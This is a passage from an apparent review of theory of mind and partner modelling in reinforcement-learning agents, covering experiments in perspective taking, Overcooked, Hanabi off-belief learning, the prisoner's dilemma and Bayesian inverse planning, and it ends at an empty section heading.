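After studying goals, the same group at the University of Tartu studied what another agent can see. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* adapts an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee gets more food when the dominant cannot see some of it, which suggests that the low-ranking animal takes the dominant's view into account.

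In the simulated version, a subordinate agent moves around a grid containing one piece of food and a dominant agent that does not learn. The subordinate gets +1000 for eating food that the dominant can't see and −1000 for eating food that it can. It also loses 0.1 at each time step, and the episode ends after 100 steps if it hasn't eaten. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view. The subordinate's network has a memory, which it needs because the food or the dominant can leave its view when it turns.

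The researchers trained four kinds of subordinate, combining two ways of seeing (from the agent's own position or on a fixed map) with two ways of moving (relative to the agent, such as "forward", or by compass direction, such as "north"). Only the agents that both saw and moved relative to themselves learned the task well. They ate 93.38% of the food they should have eaten and left alone 99.3% of the food they should have avoided, though an agent that never moved would score 100% on avoidance. Agents that saw a fixed map and moved by compass direction scored 78.49% on eating and 95.89% on avoidance. Those that saw from their own position but moved by compass direction ate only 32.59% of the food they should have eaten.

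Steering seems to account for much of this difference. The ranking reversed when the researchers removed movement and trained the network with labels to answer only whether the dominant could see the food. The network passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training with the fixed map, but reached only about 83% after twenty rounds with the self-centred view. An agent can therefore do badly on a perspective-taking task because it has trouble navigating to the food.

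Linear probes could reliably read whether the dominant saw the food in three of the four kinds of agent. The information became easier to read deeper in the network, then slightly harder near the output. For the successful agents, encoding what the dominant saw is close to what the theory requires. If the dominant can see the food about half the time, a policy that ignores the dominant's line of sight earns roughly nothing on average, while a perfect one earns nearly 500. In the two-box example, where the partner rarely watched through the window, ignoring what she saw reduced the reward by only 0.002 out of 1.

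But how much does the network have to know about seeing? There are no obstacles in this grid. Let d be the dominant's position, f the food's position and u an arrow of length one pointing the way the dominant faces. The food is in the dominant's field of view when

(f − d) · u ≥ 0

give or take the squares exactly level with it. If the dominant faces north, this amounts to checking whether the food is further north than it is. The dominant doesn't even have to be an agent. Replace it with a lamp that lights half the room, pay −1000 for food eaten in the light, and the subordinate faces the same problem, because the reward comes from the rules of the simulation and not from anything the dominant does.

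The researchers concede most of this, writing that the agents used simpler cues and probably didn't reconstruct the dominant's view. They answer the objection that the agents merely learned a change of coordinates by noting that brains also rely on such transformations for basic perspective-taking. That seems fair, since working out a line of sight is a geometrical problem for anyone. But a stronger objection is that the formula above would fail if a wall stood between the dominant and the food, and the original chimpanzee experiments did use barriers. The chimpanzees also solved the task without training on it, whereas these agents had 20 million steps of practice. The researchers therefore call the achievement "level 0" perspective-taking, one step below the level 1 that psychologists attribute to small children and chimpanzees.

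### Partners of different speeds in Overcooked

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) report the most recent and most informative of these experiments in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as many soups as possible. They used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, and rewarded it for serving soups, with some extra reward for useful actions early in training.

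The work is split into two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Mon-Williams and colleagues set each partner's speed at each job by making it wait a certain number of time steps between actions. In training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for the two jobs. In testing, they came from a different list that ran from 0 to 10. The agent can't see these numbers, but it can use an extra action to choose which job the partner works on. A partner that is quick at serving is best put on serving, so the agent has a reason to find out what each partner is good at.

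Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the internal activity of agents from three training conditions:

- Agents in the full condition met many different partners and could assign them jobs.
- Single-partner agents trained with only one partner.
- Non-influential agents met many different partners but couldn't tell them what to do.

The researchers ran each kind of agent with 46 partners in five kitchens, 20 times per combination, and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy rose during the episode in all three conditions. It rose most for agents from the full condition and least, by a clear margin, for the non-influential agents. Even agents trained with only one partner encoded more information about a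 new partner's speed than agents trained with many partners they could not influence.

The agents' behaviour was consistent with this. Agents in the full condition scored higher than both single-partner agents and agents without memory, and they were better at giving each partner the job it was faster at.

A further experiment changed the agent's partner mid-episode. Half of the training episodes included such a change at an unpredictable moment. In testing, a 600-step episode began with a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving, then switched halfway through to one with the opposite strengths. The rate of soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent moved from assigning mostly preparation to assigning mostly serving, and its internal activity came to resemble that of agents that had worked with the second kind of partner throughout. A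 fixed habit or an unrevised first impression would not produce this. However, the agent had trained on such switches, so the result doesn't show that it would cope with a kind of change it had never encountered.

### Why influence matters

The effect of influence is what we would expect from the theory. An agent that assigns jobs needs to treat a fast server and a slow server differently. If it can't assign jobs, its best action will more often be the same with both, although it may still gain by covering for a weak partner. In further support, the appendix reports that Mon-Williams and colleagues fixed the agent's own wait at two steps because a faster agent settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner, while slower agents struggled to learn anything effective. Partner modelling therefore appeared in a game whose difficulty they had adjusted to produce it. They also kept only the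 best of five training runs for each kitchen. This is a reasonable way to show that reward alone can produce partner modelling, but it doesn't show how often it will.

I would put less weight on the exact size of the gap between conditions. An agent from the full condition decides which job its partner does, and its memory may well retain those decisions. A probe could then classify the partner as a fast server because the agent keeps sending it to serve. This would show that the agent had used information about speed, but not that it kept a separate estimate of speed. For the non-influential agents, the partner changed jobs halfway through so that the agent could see it do both. If that happened within each episode, the agent had no evidence about one of the two speeds until the change, so a low score on that speed would be unavoidable for the first half of the episode.

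Training gave the single-partner agents no reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, yet the probes could partly do so from the agents' activity. A network with a memory will probably end up in a different state after watching a partner act every second step than after watching one act every ninth step, whether or not it has any use for the difference. We therefore learn little from the fact that speed can be decoded, and the evidence that training matters comes from the differences between conditions.

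### Agents that cannot see their partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which perceive only their own location, the direction they face and what they hold. The partner in this experiment only prepares ingredients, and its competence varies because it sometimes acts at random. When tested with six new partners in each of the five kitchens, blind agents trained with a range of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average. Those trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and those without memory delivered 1.08.

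The paper concludes that the blind agents also developed internal representations of their partners, but the evidence for these agents is the soup count, not a probe. Memory and varied training clearly helped, but it is less clear what the agents remembered. An agent that tries to take soup from the pot can tell from what it is holding whether there was any. It could then follow the rule "if there is no soup, fetch ingredients", which works with both good and bad partners and requires keeping track of the kitchen but not the partner. The test partners also acted randomly either at most 10% of the time or at least 90% of the time, so a single yes-or-no judgement about the partner would have been enough.

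Still, the blind agents complicate the paper's emphasis on influence. Their partner only ever did one job, so they had none to assign, yet they adapted. Both results fit the condition that the partner's ability has to change what the agent should do. This can happen because the agent controls the partner or because it has to make up for an incompetent one.

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), an agent worked with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Recurrent agents learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle and predict what came next. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The difference from the experiment with the incompetent cook is probably that the cook leaves traces that even a blind agent can bump into.

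### What probes leave open

None of the three main experiments reports results for the same probe on an untrained network. Their baselines are the raw input, random noise or agents from other training conditions. Only the comparison with other agents comes close to separating what training added from what any network would preserve from its input.

The probes also don't show that the agents use the information. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a complication specific to multiplayer games. Changing an agent's internal activity can change its next action, which changes how the other players respond and therefore every later decision. To measure the full effect, a researcher has to rerun the rest of the game from the point of the change instead of looking only at the next action.

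The opposite risk is that training fails to produce a representation that the task would reward. Allchin (2026) studied this with single agents in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. Each agent faces a hidden machine that moves between a few states in response to a string of symbols. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward if the machine finishes in the right state. In one task, the machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Because Allchin knows the machine's true state at every step, he can measure reward and representation separately.

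Agents trained with a weak method did no better than random play on the odd-or-even task, even after five times the usual training, and the probe stayed at chance. On a task that involved counting in threes, the same extra training raised the score from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and the probe improved too. Allchin also tested 103 machines in which no symbol takes two different states to the same state, so an agent that loses track can't recover by waiting for a particular symbol. Agents failed to encode the state of 86 of these machines, although their networks were large enough to do so.

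Most of those failures came with low reward, and agents only rarely earned high reward without encoding the state. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that performance comes without understanding. When a task can't be done well without tracking something hidden, agents that do it well have usually learned to track it. The difficulty for theory of mind is that few training tasks depend on other agents' beliefs in this way.

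Allchin's machines also give some idea of how hard beliefs would be to track. A partner who watches an object move ends up believing the truth about where it is, whatever she believed before, so this event leads from different states to the same one. As long as she sometimes watches, tracking her belief lacks the property that predicted failure. This is mildly encouraging, although Allchin also found failures among machines without that property.

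### Changing what the probe finds

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) altered agents' activity as well as reading it. Most of their paper is about pairs of mice, but they also trained pairs of recurrent agents on a grid. An explorer tries to reach new tiles, and a chaser tries to block it by colliding with it. Classifiers trained on the agents' activity could tell above chance when the two collided and whether the partner was approaching or escaping. Chasers whose activity reflected the explorer's behaviour more strongly caught it more often.

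Zhang and colleagues next looked for patterns of activity in one agent's network that rose and fell together with patterns in the other's. These shared patterns were common in agents trained to interact but almost absent in agents trained only to explore, even when those agents could see each other. As in Overcooked, seeing a partner had little effect when an agent's reward did not depend on that partner.

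The intervention removed the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's activity before it chose each action, then let the chase continue. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away from it. Removing a similar amount of activity at random had no significant effect, so the chaser depended on the activity it shared with the explorer. Because the game continued after each change, the test also meets the requirement that later play respond to the intervention.

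It is less clear what that activity contained. Zhang and colleagues chose the patterns because they matched the explorer's activity, but such patterns can carry information about the chaser's own movements as well as its partner's, so removing them might have damaged its ability to chase in general. A more selective test would change only the part that encodes, say, "the explorer is about to turn left" and check whether the chaser moves to cut the explorer off. Allchin ran a test of this kind on his single agents, shifting their activity towards a different state of the machine and checking whether they chose the action that suited that state.

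*Learning to work with others*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes another intervention. Recurrent agents learned to wait for each other in a task that requires two partners to coordinate their timing. Silencing the units associated with waiting affected the agents' behaviour differently from silencing those associated with starting to move. Because these units are tied to the agent's own actions, the result shows specialised machinery for cooperating but does not establish what the agent encodes about its partner.

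### No false beliefs to find

The probes in the three main experiments decoded a destination, a line of sight and a working speed. None decoded a false belief, and none could have, given the tasks. In the landmark game, every agent sees all the positions at every step. In the food task, nothing changes out of the dominant's sight, and the dominant does nothing that depends on what it believes. The Overcooked partners' networks had no memory, so the partners couldn't act on an outdated belief about where something was.

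Later probing studies have the same gap. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent starts with a private fact that takes one of three values, and the agents then exchange messages. Before any message, a probe on one agent reads the other's fact with 33.4% accuracy, which is chance. After two rounds of messages, its accuracy is 99.9%. This is unusually clean evidence that the information came from the partner, but the partner can't be wrong about the fact. A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, reports that a linear probe could read a partner's hidden intent in a nine-by-seven grid, but that the same method failed in Overcooked, where the network had a different structure.

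The experiment that comes closest to testing belief uses networks trained on labelled answers instead of reward. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues built another version of the chimpanzee task, with a large treat and a small one hidden among five boxes. An opponent goes for the best treat it knows about, and always wins a race to the same box. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view while the treats go into the boxes or change places, so it can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. The network watches this and has to pick the best box that the opponent won't choose.

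In one trial, the large treat goes into a box while the opponent can't see. The opponent then watches the small treat go into another box. Its view is blocked again, and the two treats swap places. The opponent now heads for the box where it saw the small treat, which holds the large one, so the network should choose the small treat. The network should make the same choice if the opponent knows where both treats are. A correct choice in a single trial is therefore poor evidence that a network has followed the opponent's beliefs, and Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials to distinguish between the possible explanations.

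Michelson and colleagues' networks had no components designed specifically to model others. They reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial they had trained on but did badly on most other kinds. Networks trained only on trials with no opponent or a fully informed one failed when the opponent was ignorant or mistaken. They did well only where the right treat happened to be the same size as in training, which suggests that they had learned something like "take the small one if there is an opponent". Michelson and colleagues left probing the networks for beliefs to future work. The labels in their training were the choices that would have earned the most reward, so training an agent on reward would have favoured the same rule, though with less guidance.

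*ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a Sally–Anne test set in Overcooked. An overseer watches two players in a kitchen with cupboards, and the second player rearranges the ingredients. The researchers ask the overseer both where the ingredients are and what the first player believes, which tests its knowledge of the kitchen separately from its understanding of the player. The system that did best was trained explicitly to model other agents, so its success doesn't show what an agent would learn from reward alone. Researchers could use the same kitchen to test agents like those of Mon-Williams and colleagues, if those agents were trained with partners that had a memory and sometimes went to the wrong cupboard.

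## Training partners: copies of oneself, fixed partners and varied partners

In Overcooked, agents that had trained with many partners coped better with new ones than agents that had trained with a single partner. Yet the most common way to train agents for cooperative games is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Researchers test these agents by pairing them with partners they haven't trained with, a problem called zero-shot coordination. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training, each begun from a different random starting point. If an agent scores much higher with its copy than in cross-play, its success depends on the partner it trained with.

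### Private codes

In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards. Two partners try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a self-play agent that hints "blue" to get its partner to play the leftmost card.

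Hints are scarce, so a hint that carries an instruction as well as a fact helps the pair to score. The copy always responds correctly to the instruction because both players learned the code together. The pair would have scored just as well if "red" had come to mean "play the leftmost card", so chance events early in training determine which code they learn, and another run may produce a different one. The favourite landmarks behind the failures in the Sheldon test were conventions of the same kind.

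Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, isolate the problem in a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light, which loses no points but has no fixed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either player can also quit for a small sure reward. Self-play agents use the light because it earns 10 with their copies, more than the 5 they would get by removing the barrier. In cross-play, about half the pairs read the light the same way and earn 10, while the rest lose 10, for an average of about zero. Removing the barrier would still earn 5 with any sensible partner.

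### Limiting what an agent may read into an action

Off-belief learning is a training method that finds the barrier solution. A player normally interprets a partner's action by asking why this partner would have chosen it, which is how codes get started. Under off-belief learning, the learner must interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. In Hanabi, one step of training works like this:

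1. The learner takes stock of everything it has seen, including the hints it has received.
2. A separate network, which has studied games played by π₀, proposes a hand that the learner might be holding.
3. The learner chooses an action, and the program simulates what would follow if that hand were real, with the partner replying according to π₁.
4. The learner adjusts its estimate of the action's value towards the simulated result.

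If τᵢ is what player i has seen and τ is a full history of the game, hidden cards included, the value that the learner estimates is

V(τᵢ) = E over τ drawn from B₀(τᵢ) of [ V^π₁(τ) ]

Here B₀(τᵢ) gives the probability of each full history assuming π₀ produced it, and V^π₁(τ) is the expected reward from then on if everyone follows π₁.

In the basic version, π₀ acts at random. A random player is no more likely to hint "green" when the green card is playable, so the learner can infer from the hint only that the card is green. Players then gain nothing by using codes, because no player is allowed to interpret them. The learner still benefits from sending useful facts, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. A learner that simply trained with a random partner would not learn to send them. In the pet game, it would quit for a reward of 1 because it would expect Bob to guess at random.

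Hu and colleagues prove that the method leads to a single policy for any given π₀ if players take turns and choose with a little randomness, which settles ties. Because π₀ fixes how players interpret past actions, the best choice on the last turn can be determined first, then the best choice on the turn before, and so on back to the start. The proof fails when players choose simultaneously. For example, two strangers who must pick the same box at the same time have no past actions to interpret, and the method can settle on either box.

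Repeating the procedure with the trained π₁ in place of π₀ gives a level-2 agent, which interprets past actions as those of a player who shares useful facts. If such a partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Hu and colleagues went up to level 4. The last column of the table gives scores for play with an agent trained to imitate people's games.

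| Training method | With copies | Cross-play | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an earlier method, SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had a different network design, so the comparison with them is rough, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point drop in cross-play. The level 1 agents play well with unfamiliar partners because they model their partners less, drawing no conclusions from a partner's choices. The "belief" in the method's name is the learner's belief about its own cards.

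### Training with a model of people

An agent can also train with a fixed partner that stands in for the people it will eventually work with. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of Overcooked to test this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They collected about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens, split them in half, and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. The agent trained with one of these models and was tested with the other in place of a person.

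Self-play agents did far worse with the stand-in than with their own copies, and struggled to match even the imitator's score. Agents trained with the imitator did much better. Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online to play with the agents. The imitator-trained agents outscored both self-play agents and agents trained in a population in three of the five kitchens, and roughly tied with the better of the two in the other two kitchens. Their overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population training), though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people helped the self-play agents by learning to work around their habits.

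Those habits were rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the imitator used both pots and took either route, depending on the situation. But an inaccurate model of the partner could also hurt performance. A planner that relied on one imitator got stuck in loops when paired with the other, and sometimes did much worse than a planner that assumed an ideal partner.

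Carroll and colleagues doubted that their main result arose simply because the imitator behaved more erratically than a trained agent and so exposed the learner to more situations. One reason was that population training should also have made agents more robust, but it didn't solve the problem.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Six years later, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found good evidence in *OvercookedV2* for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. They first showed how that explanation could work in a variant of the pet game. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the pet, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button she presses. Self-play agents still failed with partners they had not trained with, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used.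 A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random always guessed correctly, whoever his partner was.

To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let ten independently trained agents play each other and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. They then trained agents in self-play as before, but started each game from one of the saved states, so no agent trained with an unfamiliar partner. The table gives average scores for three of the five kitchens, because the other two had almost no gap to begin with.

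| Kitchen | Self-play, with copies | Self-play, cross-play | Saved states, with copies | Saved states, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked largely because they encounter unfamiliar states. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where training on saved states removed 87% of the gap. It removed 58% in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring, where agents have to agree on a direction, so conventions probably account for some of the rest. The saved states also came from games between the kinds of agent that later met in the test, so the training was unusually well matched to it. Even so, the change greatly improved play with strangers without teaching the agents anything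 about how strangers choose their actions.

In the original game, both cooks see everything, so they have nothing to tell each other. OvercookedV2 limits each cook's view and often shows the required recipe to only one of them. Self-play agents then invent codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In one layout, cooks can agree on a code only by noticing which deliveries succeed. Self-play agents scored 145 there with copies of themselves but −81 in cross-play, because wrong deliveries lose points. Saved states raised the cross-play score only to −55. They raised it from 36 to 112 in a layout where a cook reveals the recipe by starting to make it.

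Every method that Gessler and colleagues tried failed in those layouts, which have since been solved. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished program plays without the model. In the layout with the −81, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 in cross-play. Programs by the best language models beat all the earlier methods in all six layouts.

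The only feedback came from self-play, so training with copies doesn't by itself produce private codes. The goal differed from that of ordinary self-play training, because Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would work with unknown partners. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The models also had knowledge from their training on text, and independent runs share that knowledge. Some models recognised the benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and its programs still beat every earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program against, which supplied some of the variety that self-play lacks.

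A written description can also supply the conventions. When paired with a Hanabi program that follows human players' conventions, a level-4 off-belief agent scored 5.19 and Fable's programs scored 14.87. Once Fable had a written description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the human-style program scores when paired with a copy of itself.

### Adapting to an opponent within a game

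Partners in these cooking and card games share a goal. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied self-interested agents playing 100 rounds of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators therefore gain 1 point each, two defectors gain nothing, and a lone defector gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1.

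Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. A simple opponent consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these numbers at random, so the opponents varied widely. The learner had to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent it was facing.

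Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One, A2C, is a standard algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions that turn out well in the simulation. Agents trained with either method ended up cooperating with other learners. Weis and colleagues then trained agents in stages to trace how this cooperation arose.

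Agents that trained only with the simple opponents learned to identify an opponent during the game and switch to the reply with the highest payoff. Their networks' weights stayed fixed throughout the game, so they adapted using their memory of earlier rounds.

The researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it, which is possible because the frozen agent adapts. Suppose an extortioner always defects after its opponent defects, and cooperates 75% of the time after its opponent cooperates. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points in the next round, so its best reply is to keep cooperating. It then averages 0.5 points a round, while the extortioner averages 1.25. This strategy would not work against an opponent that always defected.

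When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each made cooperation the other's highest-reward reply. Both cooperated more as each game went on, and training then reinforced this shift across games.

In the mixed pool, the simple opponents make it worthwhile for an agent to keep adapting, and other learners exploit that adaptability until both sides cooperate. Cooperation was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection.

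Two ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient, support this account. The first removed the simple opponents. Agents then had no reason to learn to adapt, and they ended in mutual defection. (For the predictive method, the researchers also had to replace the initial training data, which came from games between simple opponents.) The second removed the need to infer what the opponent was like. At the start of each game, agents received either a simple opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. They could learn one policy for simple opponents and another for learners, so the habit of adapting need not have carried over.

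A2C has no component for modelling other agents, so in this game the pool of opponents mattered more than the algorithm. However, the agents inferred only their opponents' habits, since a simple opponent has no beliefs that could be false.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had earlier built more into the training by deriving a rule that accounts for co-players' own trial-and-error learning. Their agents use long histories that contain traces of that learning, and they also came to cooperate in standard social dilemmas. According to Weis and colleagues, this approach needs "naive" learners that update often and other agents that update slowly enough to observe those updates. In the mixed pool, agents adapt within a single game, which replaces the naive learners' updates, so nobody has to assign the two roles.

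### Extra training in predicting partners

If varied partners create a need to model others, training agents directly to predict their partners might help every agent. *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, tested this in two Overcooked kitchens. Besides playing, agents had to predict their partner's next action, its next goal (such as fetching a tomato) and the internal activity of its network. Ruhdorfer calls these theory-of-mind tasks, although none tests reasoning about false beliefs.

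Some agents trained in self-play, and others trained by a method called MEP, with a population designed to behave in varied ways. The numbers are average rewards, and each row compares agents that faced similar sets of partners.

| Training partners | Kitchen | Tested with | No extra tasks | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Asymmetric Advantages | Copies | 187.7 | 308.3 |
| Copies | Asymmetric Advantages | Other agents | 204.4 | 177.3 |
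| Copies | Many Orders | Copies | 105.5 | 129.6 |
| Copies | Many Orders | Other agents | 86.7 | 75.2 |
| Varied | Asymmetric Advantages | Other agents | 426.4 | 432.4 |
| Varied | Many Orders | Other agents | 185.0 | 271.5 |

The extra tasks made self-play agents better at the game but worse with other partners. Ruhdorfer attributes this to the tasks biasing an agent towards the partners it trains with, which is harmful if its only partner is a copy of itself. One scripted partner puts onions in the pot but never delivers a soup. From one of the two starting positions, self-play agents without the extra tasks scored 0.6 with this partner, while those trained with all three scored 0.0 because they waited for it to deliver the soup.

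It is less certain that the extra tasks help agents trained with varied partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, the gain for MEP was small, and the two versions with fewer tasks did slightly worse than the version with none. With scripted partners, the tasks raised MEP's average from 204.7 to 307.2 but hardly changed the results of HSP, a method that already trains with strongly biased partners. In Many Orders, a published HSP agent beat every agent with extra tasks. Ruhdorfer then retrained HSP from scratch on his own population, and its score with other agents fell from 356.6 to 267.1. Only one of the three versions with extra tasks beat the lower score, so luck in building the population mattered more than the tasks.

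### How much variety, and of what kind

Training with more varied partners doesn't always make an agent better at working with strangers. In a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues built an Overcooked population with a search method that rewards teams for dividing up the work in different ways. They compared it with four existing kinds of population. Theirs varied most in how teams divided the work, but the agent that trained with it did worst with strangers, scoring 0.24 on a normalised scale where the others scored between 0.38 and 0.51.

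They also measured how far each agent relied on an implicit model of its partner by swapping the partner halfway through a game for another from the training population and recording how much the score fell. An agent with a model of its first partner should be wrong about the second. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between this measure and performance with strangers was 0.7, compared with 0.3 for variety in skill and −0.4 for variety in the division of work.

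With only five populations, about 12% of random orderings would give a correlation of 0.7 or more. The measure is also ambiguous, because a small loss after a swap can mean that the agent updated its model of the partner quickly or that it had no model. The agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues recovered after a swap because they revised their model. A large loss can also come from the new partner, which takes over a kitchen in a state it wouldn't have produced itself. Hedayatian and colleagues have stronger support for their negative result, that a population can vary a great deal without teaching an agent to adapt.

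Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, suggest a reason. In their signalling game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess and scores 0 if he passes. He then learns the true number. Each Alice has her own code, and a game lasts 16 rounds, so Bob has time to learn the code. Yet as the pool of training partners grew, a single Bob trained with all of them tended to settle on a fixed policy that suited the average partner. Such a compromise is easier to find than a policy that learns many codes and remembers which one is in use. An agent that inferred its partner's intentions and chose among specialist policies did better with large pools, which is an argument for a separate component that infers intentions.

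### From success with strangers to beliefs

Ni's game also shows when behaviour alone can establish that an agent models its partner. Two Alices may send the same signal for different numbers, so no single reply suits both. A Bob that reliably scores well with unfamiliar codes must therefore carry information about its current Alice from one round to the next. We can't conclude this from behaviour alone in most of the other tests, because agents also improved with strangers by ignoring what a partner's choices might reveal, or by practising from unfamiliar states.

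Hanabi between strangers produces false beliefs, whereas Bob in Ni's game has to remember one of Alice's habits. Suppose one player hints "blue" to identify a blue card, but a partner with a private code takes the hint to mean that her leftmost card is playable. The first player can see the partner's whole hand, and could in principle work out what she wrongly believes and correct it with another hint. An off-belief agent doesn't learn its partner's code in this way, and Hu and colleagues say that adapting within a game would need fundamentally new methods. A final score doesn't show whether an agent noticed the misunderstanding, let alone whether it represented the mistaken belief.

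Chirra and colleagues collected programs that people can read, which allows a more direct check for belief models. They report that some of these programs model a partner's responses, detect when the partner departs from an agreed convention, and set up a new one. A program could set up a new convention just by following a rule such as "after a wrong delivery, change the signal". A variable that stores what the partner thinks is true would be evidence of a belief model if the program kept it separate from its own record of the game and used it to choose its next move.

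## Adding an explicit model of others' beliefs

Training with varied partners may or may not lead a network to represent what a partner thinks. Engineers can instead add an explicit belief model, a part that they build or train specifically to estimate what other agents believe or privately know. This usually changes several things at once, because the system may also gain labels, parameters or information about its co-players that an ordinary agent never receives. Any of these could raise its score. Belief models also differ in what they estimate, from another agent's beliefs to a hidden card.

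### From an action to a belief

Planning starts from what someone believes and wants and works out what she will do. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to go the other way. Suppose someone wants her keys, and an observer gives even odds that she thinks they are in the drawer or in her bag. She would walk to the drawer with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If she does walk to the drawer, the probability that she thinks the keys are there becomes

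(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

This calculation does not use the keys' real location, so an observer who knows they are in the car gets the same answer. The method therefore keeps the modelled person's belief separate from the facts by construction.

The walk is weaker evidence if her goal is also uncertain. Suppose she is equally likely to want a pen, which she knows is in the drawer, and would walk there to fetch it with the same probability of 0.9. If she thinks her keys are in her bag, she would then walk to the drawer with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so seeing her do so raises the probability that she thinks the keys are in the drawer to only 0.62. Models in Bayesian theory of mind, the research programme built on inverse planning, therefore infer beliefs and desires together, and later models also infer what the person has seen.

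The figures 0.9 and 0.2 come from a model of how a roughly rational person would act on each belief. In classic inverse planning, a researcher writes that model by hand. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, show how much the results depend on it. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places by nearly the shortest route. An inverse planner that assumed near-shortest routes identified the right destination 93% of the time after seeing the whole walk, compared with 56% for their own neural network. Halfway through the walk, the two were about level, at 35% and 36%. The planner's assumption was true in this simulation, and the researchers warn that such methods can do worse when real behaviour breaks the assumptions.

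### Planning with models of other agents

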